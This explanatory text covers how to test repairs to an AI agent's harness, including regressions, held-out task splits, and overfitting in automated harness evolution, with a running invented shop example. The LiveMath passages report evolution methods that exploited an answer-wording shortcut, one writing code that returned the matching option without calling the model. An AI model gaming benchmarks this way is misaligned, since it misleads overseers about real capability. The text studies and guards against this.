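A general repair can do more damage than a patch because it affects more tasks. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash read full evidence of an agent's failures and edited its harness. Of 39 valid edits, 12 raised the success rate, 21 lowered it and 6 made no difference. The worst edit forced the agent to act on a rough guess about its progress, and successes in that batch fell from seven out of ten to none. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports a change that shortened the history of long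 tasks but also deleted customers' requests in a banking benchmark.

The shop's order check could cause similar trouble. If a customer calls the kettle a "water boiler", a check that compares exact words would block the correct refund. The team needs to test the repair on tasks with unusual item names to find out whether it prevents more failures than it causes.

### Deming's funnel experiment

Changing a process after every bad result can make it worse even if the changes never accumulate. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this with an experiment he credited to Lloyd Nelson. A person repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target, and the marble rolls a random distance before it stops. *Tampering Dynamics*, by Georgantzas and Orsini, reports that moving the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last error doubles the variance of the results,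 compared with leaving the funnel alone.

To see why, let *e*ₜ be the random part of drop *t* and *f*ₜ the funnel's distance from the target. The marble stops at *f*ₜ + *e*ₜ, and the person moves the funnel by the same amount in the opposite direction. Its new position is

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − (*f*ₜ + *e*ₜ) = −*e*ₜ

Each correction carries the last drop's random error into the next drop, so the next marble stops at *e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ. The two random errors are independent, so the variance is *σ*² + *σ*² = 2*σ*².

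Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* gives Deming's example of 15 drops. The average squared distance from the target is 7.6 with a fixed funnel and 20.7 with a correction after each drop. The second figure is more than double the first, which can easily happen by chance in such a short series.

The closest equivalent for the shop is a setting that can be too high or too low, such as how readily the agent asks customers to confirm an order. One customer complains about a wrong refund, so the team tells the agent to ask more often. Another complains about needless questions, so the team tells it to ask less. If the original setting was about right and both complaints were due to chance, these changes would only make the agent less consistent.

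The analogy is limited because most patches add an instruction instead of moving a setting by a measured amount, so there is no reason to expect the variance to double exactly. The funnel also starts out correctly aimed, whereas the shop's agent chooses the wrong order in 30% of exposed trials. If the funnel were off target by *d*, leaving it alone would give an average squared error of *σ*² + *d*². Correcting after every drop would still give 2*σ*², which is smaller if *d* is greater than *σ*. Macgregor (1990) points out in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that continuous process industries have used active control with excellent results for decades.

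One result is still poor evidence that anything has changed. Deming distinguished common causes, which are always part of a process, from special causes, which are rare events that need immediate action. The agent's tendency to confuse orders is a common cause, and the order check reduces it by changing the process. A revoked access token is a special cause, and the team should replace the token as soon as they find out.

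### Deciding what to repair first

The team can rank possible repairs by comparing the harm each would prevent with its cost. Let *f* be the number of failures in a class per 10,000 conversations, *r* the share that the repair would remove, and *h* the average harm from one failure. Let *g* be the harm from failures that appear after the repair, including regressions and failures it unmasks. If the repair takes *c* hours to build and test, then

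score = (*f* × *r* × *h* − *g*) / *c*

Song and colleagues chose their targets with a simpler version, plotting how often each part of a task occurred against how often the agent failed at it. Multiplying the two gives the frequency, *f*, but leaves out harm and cost.

In this invented example, *g* is zero at first. Five percent of real customers have several orders, and the agent chooses the wrong one 30% of the time, which gives 150 wrong-order failures per 10,000 conversations.

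| Failure class | Failures per 10,000 | Share removed | Harm per failure | Hours | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 150 | 80% | $30 | 40 | $90 |
| Miscounted return period | 120 | 90% | $15 | 30 | $54 |
| Wrong amount | 60 | 50% | $20 | 20 | $30 |
| Another customer's details disclosed | 1 | 90% | $10,000 | 30 | $300 |

Allowing for later failures lowers the score for wrong orders. The repair would prevent 120 wrong orders per 10,000 conversations, but about 22 of those conversations would fail at a later stage. If each later failure costs $20, *g* is about $450 and the score falls to $79 per hour. The ranking stays the same, but it would change if the order check took 80 hours to build instead of 40. The team should try a few plausible values before relying on the ranking.

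The team should fix the disclosure first, although it is the rarest failure. One case in 10,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000. Waiting would improve the estimate but allow more disclosures, so the team should block the behaviour at once, even if the first fix is crude. *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a system for automatic repair, similarly gives a failure its own group when it resembles no others, so that a large class doesn't absorb a rare but critical failure.

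An urgent fix for one case still needs testing on variants. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's files, a code check blocked "git reset --hard", a command that could delete unsaved work, but it matched only those exact words and missed the same command with an extra option after "git". It also blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command. The shop's block could similarly catch another customer's email address but miss a phone number, or stop the agent from repeating a customer's own details.

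## Testing whether a repair holds on other tasks and over time

In the invented example, the shop's order check cut wrong orders from 60 to 12. The team measured this on the same 100 tasks whose failures it had read while designing the check, so the result may not carry over to other customers. That risk grows with each further repair, because the team keeps only the changes that score well on those tasks.

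### How repeated repair inflates a score

Suppose the team tries 20 rewordings of the prompt, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. With five trials on each of the 100 tasks, variation between runs gives each measured rate a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The highest of 20 such results averages 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the chosen version will appear to gain about 2.7 points. With one trial per task, it would appear to gain about 6 points.

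Running the chosen version again would expose that error, but not a change that happens to suit these particular tasks. Most changes help with some requests and hurt with others. Suppose the effect of each rewording averages zero over everything customers might ask, but varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its average effect on a set of 100 tasks then has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 20 such rewordings would appear to gain about 4.6 points. It would still gain about 3 points in further runs on the same tasks, but nothing on new tasks.

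This happens even if nobody tries to game the test. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRSI* that each new change depends on what the earlier rounds measured on the same tasks. They study harness evolution, in which a language model repeatedly reads an agent's failures, edits the harness and keeps the edits that score best. The shop's team does much the same by hand, so research on harness evolution is useful evidence of how much of a gain carries over to new tasks.

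An automatic system can also find shortcuts that a person might miss. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, ran three harness-evolution methods on LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. Of the 35 questions used for evolution, 21 had an option stating that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. Whenever this kind of option appeared, it was the right answer. All three methods found this pattern, and one wrote code that searched for the wording and returned the matching option without calling the model.

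### Separate tasks for repair, selection and the final test

The usual remedy is to divide the tasks into repair tasks, selection tasks and final tasks. The team reads traces only from the repair tasks, uses the selection tasks to choose between candidate repairs, and runs the final tasks after it has chosen one. The selection and final tasks are both held out, because nobody reads their traces during the repair, but only the final tasks give an unbiased result, because the selection tasks have influenced the choice.

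A team starting from scratch should make this division before it reads any traces. The shop's team has already read failures from across its whole set, so all 100 tasks belong to the repair group. A colleague who isn't working on the repair writes 100 new tasks from other incidents and ordinary conversations, 40 for selection and 60 for the final test.

As with the grader's labels, the team should divide the tasks by incident so that related cases stay together. If its 100 tasks were five variants of each of 20 complaints, a random split into halves would put variants of about 19 of the complaints on both sides. Splitting by date can also help, since tasks from next month's conversations resemble the agent's future work more closely than a random sample of last month's.

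In this invented case, 24 of the 60 final tasks involve a customer with several orders, which gives 120 exposed trials per version.

| Tasks | Wrong orders before | Wrong orders after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair tasks | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 24 points |
| Final tasks | 36 of 120 (30%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 15 points |

The repair works on new tasks, but less well than on the repair tasks. The 15-point fall has a 95% margin of about ±10 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same task and 0.7 between the two versions' task averages. The team should report the 15-point fall as its result.

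If anyone reads the traces of the 18 remaining failures to improve the check, the final tasks become repair tasks. Looking only at the score also makes the final tasks a less reliable test, though more slowly. If the team tried five versions that improved nothing on the 60 final tasks and reported the best score, run-to-run variation alone would produce an apparent gain of about 2 points. A simple rule is to run the final tasks once per release, write down every use, and replace the tasks after a few uses.

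### Deciding whether to accept a change

A repair should reduce the failures it targets without breaking too much else. The team needs to state both conditions before it sees the results. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, turn them into a formal test. They keep a sample of tasks from earlier work, called anchors, and hide them from the system that proposes changes. Let Δ be the new version's gain on the current selection tasks. Let *D* be the number of anchors that the present version passes and the new one fails. The system accepts a valid change only if

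Δ ≥ *δ* and *D* ≤ *B*

where *δ* is the smallest acceptable gain and *B* is the largest acceptable number of regressions. *AgentDevel* (2026) similarly bases the decision to release a new version on which cases change from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

Kang and colleagues varied *B* while an agent learned four kinds of text question in turn, with 80 anchors for each kind it had already learned. They measured forgetting as the average drop from the agent's best score on each earlier kind of question to its final score on that kind.

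| Regressions allowed (*B*) | Final average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.25% | 0.39 points |
| 1 | 63.46% | 1.22 points |
| 3 | 62.04% | 2.00 points |
| No limit | 60.13% | 3.45 points |

Each looser limit on regressions led to more forgetting. Accuracy was highest with one regression allowed, but the differences are small, and in another experiment the version without a limit did best, at 76.10% against 70.65%. A strict limit can block useful changes. Even with *B* = 0 the agent forgot a little, because the anchors are only a sample of what it could do before.

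Random failures also affect the choice of *B*. With 50 regression tasks, each with a 99% chance of passing, a limit of zero failures would reject a harmless repair about 39% of the time. Allowing one failure would reduce this to 9%, and rerunning the failed tasks would reduce it further. The allowance should not cover some failures, such as giving one customer another's address.

Small losses can add up if each new version only has to be about as good as the one before. Xia and colleagues prevent this by comparing every candidate with the best score so far. They first run the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies, then reject any candidate that falls further below the best score than this variation would explain. A candidate that uses more computation must also show a larger gain. Before a candidate is scored, a language model reads the proposed edit and rejects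 it if it contains task names, answers or other details of the repair tasks, so a rejected edit never gets a score that could make it look attractive.

Acceptance rules seem to be worth the trouble. HarnessFix did worse on all four of its benchmarks when Chen and colleagues removed its rule.

### How repairs cause regressions

The parts of a harness affect each other. Kang and colleagues note that a change to memory can alter what the agent retrieves for an old request, and a change to routing can break a sequence of steps that used to work. Because the model stays the same, the team may not think to retest requests that seem unrelated to the repair.

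*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes what can happen without such a test. Its system accepted any new version of a harness that ran, without comparing scores. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of four models that edited their own harnesses, first changed its harness to delete old messages from long conversations. This removed information the agent needed, so its runs became longer. Luna misclassified the extra length as useless repetition and deleted still more, cutting the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three further rounds. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%, and the average score on held-out tasks ended 9.2 points lower than it started. A comparison on a few dozen conversations after the first edit would probably have stopped this.

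A regression set catches only the kinds of failure it covers. In a later stage of the same research, GPT-5.6 Sol received the results of 20 tasks it had solved before, along with those of its new tasks. Its last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible in GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent handles a user's everyday apps. None of the 20 old tasks belonged to that category, and the GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%.

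A larger test set is more likely to catch damage that is spread across all requests. If a repair breaks 5% of them, a random set of 50 tasks has a 92% chance of including at least one that breaks. If the damage is confined to one type of request, the set needs to include that type. To test the order check, the shop should include requests with unusual item names, customers who want to return two items from different orders, and customers who describe a gift someone else bought.

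The team should run this set after every change, including changes written by a coding agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the last. In 23 to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke at least one test that the code had previously passed. The agents received no test results from outside and later fixed only 14 to 33% of the test failures.

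### What studies with held-out tasks have found

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolution, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test. It evolved the harness with AHE, which can change the prompts, tools and most other parts of a harness. On the 34 test tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Their average score was 63.2% before and after.

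The paper attributes this to severe overfitting, but the gain was small even when the researchers ran the same method on all 89 tasks and tested it on those same tasks. The average pass rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The result is also imprecise. With two runs of 34 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be at least ±11 points for each model and about ±7 for the average of the three, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 4 or 5 points.

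Other researchers have found gains on held-out tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) evolved a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. The table lists their result with three others, including HarnessFix's on a slightly earlier version of Terminal-Bench.

| Study | Model | Held-out tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | Average of three | 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
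| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning | 450 from SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five benchmarks | 55.7% | 60.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 34 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17.6% | 26.5% |

The method of repair explains part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also ran AHE on their tasks, from the same starting harness. AHE gained 9.0 points on the 50 evolution tasks but only 3.1 on the 450 others. Their own method, HarnessCompass, gained 12.0 and 8.8 points respectively. HarnessCompass bans edits that name a task, a test or a piece of the code under repair, and every lesson it writes must include the conditions under which it applies. AHE's 3.1-point gain is also compatible with the flat result on Terminal-Bench, given the wide margin of error there.

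Adding parts of HarnessCompass one at a time produced a clear case of overfitting. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the agent scored 62.0% on the evolution tasks and 58.4% on the held-out tasks. When the system also asked the agent what had hindered it, the evolution score rose to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. A final step removed redundant and overly specific edits, which kept the evolution score at 66.0% and raised the held-out score to 60.4%. Someone who saw only the evolution scores would have thought the second version was as good as the third.

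This experiment split the tasks at random, so both sides of the split contain tasks from the same code repositories, and 231 of the 500 tasks come from one repository, Django. Some of the gain may therefore depend on familiar repositories, although the repository a task comes from usually explains little of the variation in SWE-bench scores.

Gains also depend on the quality of the original harness. The multi-benchmark research started from a 49-line program with no limit on how much text a tool could return, and 4 to 7% of runs ended in an error. Fixing such faults helps on almost any task. On five benchmarks not used to evolve the harness, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12.5 points on average, but most of that came from one search benchmark, where the score rose from 34% to 90% after the harness began shortening long outputs. The other four gained 1.6 points on average, with an interval that included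 zero. The evolved harness did about as well as Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. A team whose harness already handles long outputs and timeouts would probably gain less.

Using new tasks in every round may also have protected this system from overfitting. It drew 60 training tasks per round, 12 from each benchmark, and used each only once. The gains still varied by model. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, with an interval that included zero, and Luna got worse.

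*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* suggests that Terminal-Bench scores have little room to improve and don't depend much on the harness. The multi-benchmark results cast doubt on this for newer models. On held-out tasks from the same Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7% with the 49-line harness, 78.2% with Codex and 84.7% with its evolved harnesses.

Xia and colleagues used a harder test by running their evolved harnesses on different benchmarks. Their coding harness gained 6.0 points on the Terminal-Bench tasks used for evolution but only 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. Their engineering-design harness kept more of its gain, improving by 4.9 points on one benchmark and 4.3 on another.

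### When held-out tasks hide overfitting

Held-out tasks can contain the same flaw that a repair exploits. In LiveMath, the answer option about a stronger result also appears in 53 of the 124 final questions and is always correct there. A small model with an evolved harness answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, so its overall score of 60% is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

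Ding and colleagues' method for detecting this splits the gain on the evolution tasks into three parts:

- **Overfitting:** how far the score falls when the researchers disable the shortcuts they find in the new harness.
- **Extra computation:** how much the old harness gains when it may use as much computation as the new one, for example by answering several times and taking a vote.
- **Remainder:** whatever is left, which is the most that could come from a generally better harness.

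Of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution method tested, 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The averages by benchmark, calculated from the published results and rounded, differ widely.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
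| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The 89% for ALFWorld is the most striking figure because the held-out test did not reveal a problem. Ding and colleagues had kept entire task types out of the evolution set, and the evolved harnesses still did almost as well on those types. One harness had grown from 66 lines of code to 503 and never called the language model. It contained a list of where objects usually are and fixed procedures, such as using the fridge to cool things. It passed every evolution task and 93.3% of the final tasks because the simulation follows the same rules throughout. The researchers suspect that the strong model writing the harness already contained knowledge of the benchmark.

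Whether such rules count as overfitting depends on what the harness is for. The shop's agent will only ever work with the shop's own tools, so a rule that fits the format of the lookup tool is useful. Rules that recognise the wording of the test customers are overfitting because they may not help new customers. The team can check for this by rewording some of the final tasks.

A large remainder doesn't guarantee that a repair will hold either. In two of the SWE-bench combinations, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra computation, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on held-out tasks. Choosing the harness by its score on separate selection tasks is only a partial safeguard. It improved the final result in 10 of 16 cases and worsened it in 6.

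The order check may also use extra computation. If it makes a second model call before each refund, the team should compare it with a version of the old agent that uses a second call to review its own choice. If both do equally well, the gain is real but doesn't come from the check's design.

### How a set ages

Even if the team follows all these rules, a set becomes less useful as the agent improves, because fewer failing tasks remain. If the agent passes 97 of 100 tasks with one trial each, only three tasks can improve, but a paired test needs at least six changes in one direction to reach significance. The set can still reveal regressions, but it can't show that a new version is better.

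Test tasks can also leak to the agent. A public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, or the agent may find the answers online. The shop's tasks are private, so a leak is more likely to come from a developer copying a good test conversation into the prompt as an example. The team can check for this before each test by searching the prompt and memory for names, order numbers and phrases from the held-out tasks.

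Meanwhile, the shop's policies and the mix of customer requests change. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, an agent that follows the new policy will fail an old task whose expected answer is a refusal. If refunds grew from 10% to 30% of requests, the reweighted pass rate would fall from 82.5% to 77.5% even though the agent had not become worse.

### Changing the set without losing the series

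The team should move tasks the agent reliably passes to the regression set. It should also regularly correct or remove tasks that a new policy has made wrong, retire any that have leaked, and add new incidents to replace them. An incident that prompted a repair belongs with the repair tasks, since the team has read its trace. For the final test, someone outside the repair team should set aside other conversations before anyone studies them.

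The old and new sets will usually differ in difficulty, so their pass rates can't be compared directly. To make them comparable, the team runs the old and new agents on both sets. In this invented example, version 2 of the set keeps 60 tasks from version 1 and replaces the other 40.

| Tasks | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: all 100 tasks | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| The 60 tasks in both versions | 88.0% | 91.0% |
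| The 40 tasks new in version 2 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Version 2: all 100 tasks | 72.8% | 78.6% |

If the team had tested the old agent only on version 1 and the new agent only on version 2, the pass rate would have appeared to drop from 92.0% to 78.6%. The overlap separates this 13.4-point drop into a 19.2-point loss from harder tasks and a 5.8-point gain from the improved agent. A chart of the results should show a break where the set changes and plot both agents on each side of it.

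The overlap is also a check on the new set. If the new agent does better on version 1 but worse on version 2, the team should read the traces before deciding which result to believe. Either the added tasks are faulty, or the agent has improved mainly on requests that customers no longer make. Running the old agent requires its original harness and access to the same model. Providers withdraw old models, so the team should run the overlap as soon as the new set is ready.

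### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified went through all of this in about two years. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 tasks from the older SWE-bench, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them. By early 2026 the best published scores were around 80% and rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It had found serious faults in most of the 138 hard tasks it audited, so an agent that did exactly as asked could not pass part of the remaining 20%. Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which suggests that the tasks had leaked into training data. A higher score could mean that a model had been trained on more of the answers.

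OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but frontier models soon solved most of its public tasks, and by July OpenAI had found that many of those tasks were broken too. A team that relied on either benchmark had to change benchmarks twice in a year, and needed overlapping runs on the old and new ones to know whether its agent had improved.

SWE-bench Verified no longer ranks frontier models reliably, but researchers still use it to compare harnesses. It works best for this when the model's score leaves room to improve. HarnessCompass raised GPT-5.4's score on all 500 tasks from 51.8% to 61.0% with extended reasoning turned off. In the multi-benchmark research, the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78% with the 49-line harness, 80% with Codex and 78% with the evolved harness, so the benchmark barely separated a minimal harness from a commercial one. Leakage affects harness comparisons less than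 model rankings, because both harnesses use a model that has seen the same answers. It can still hide a real improvement, since a model that remembers a fix may pass with any harness.
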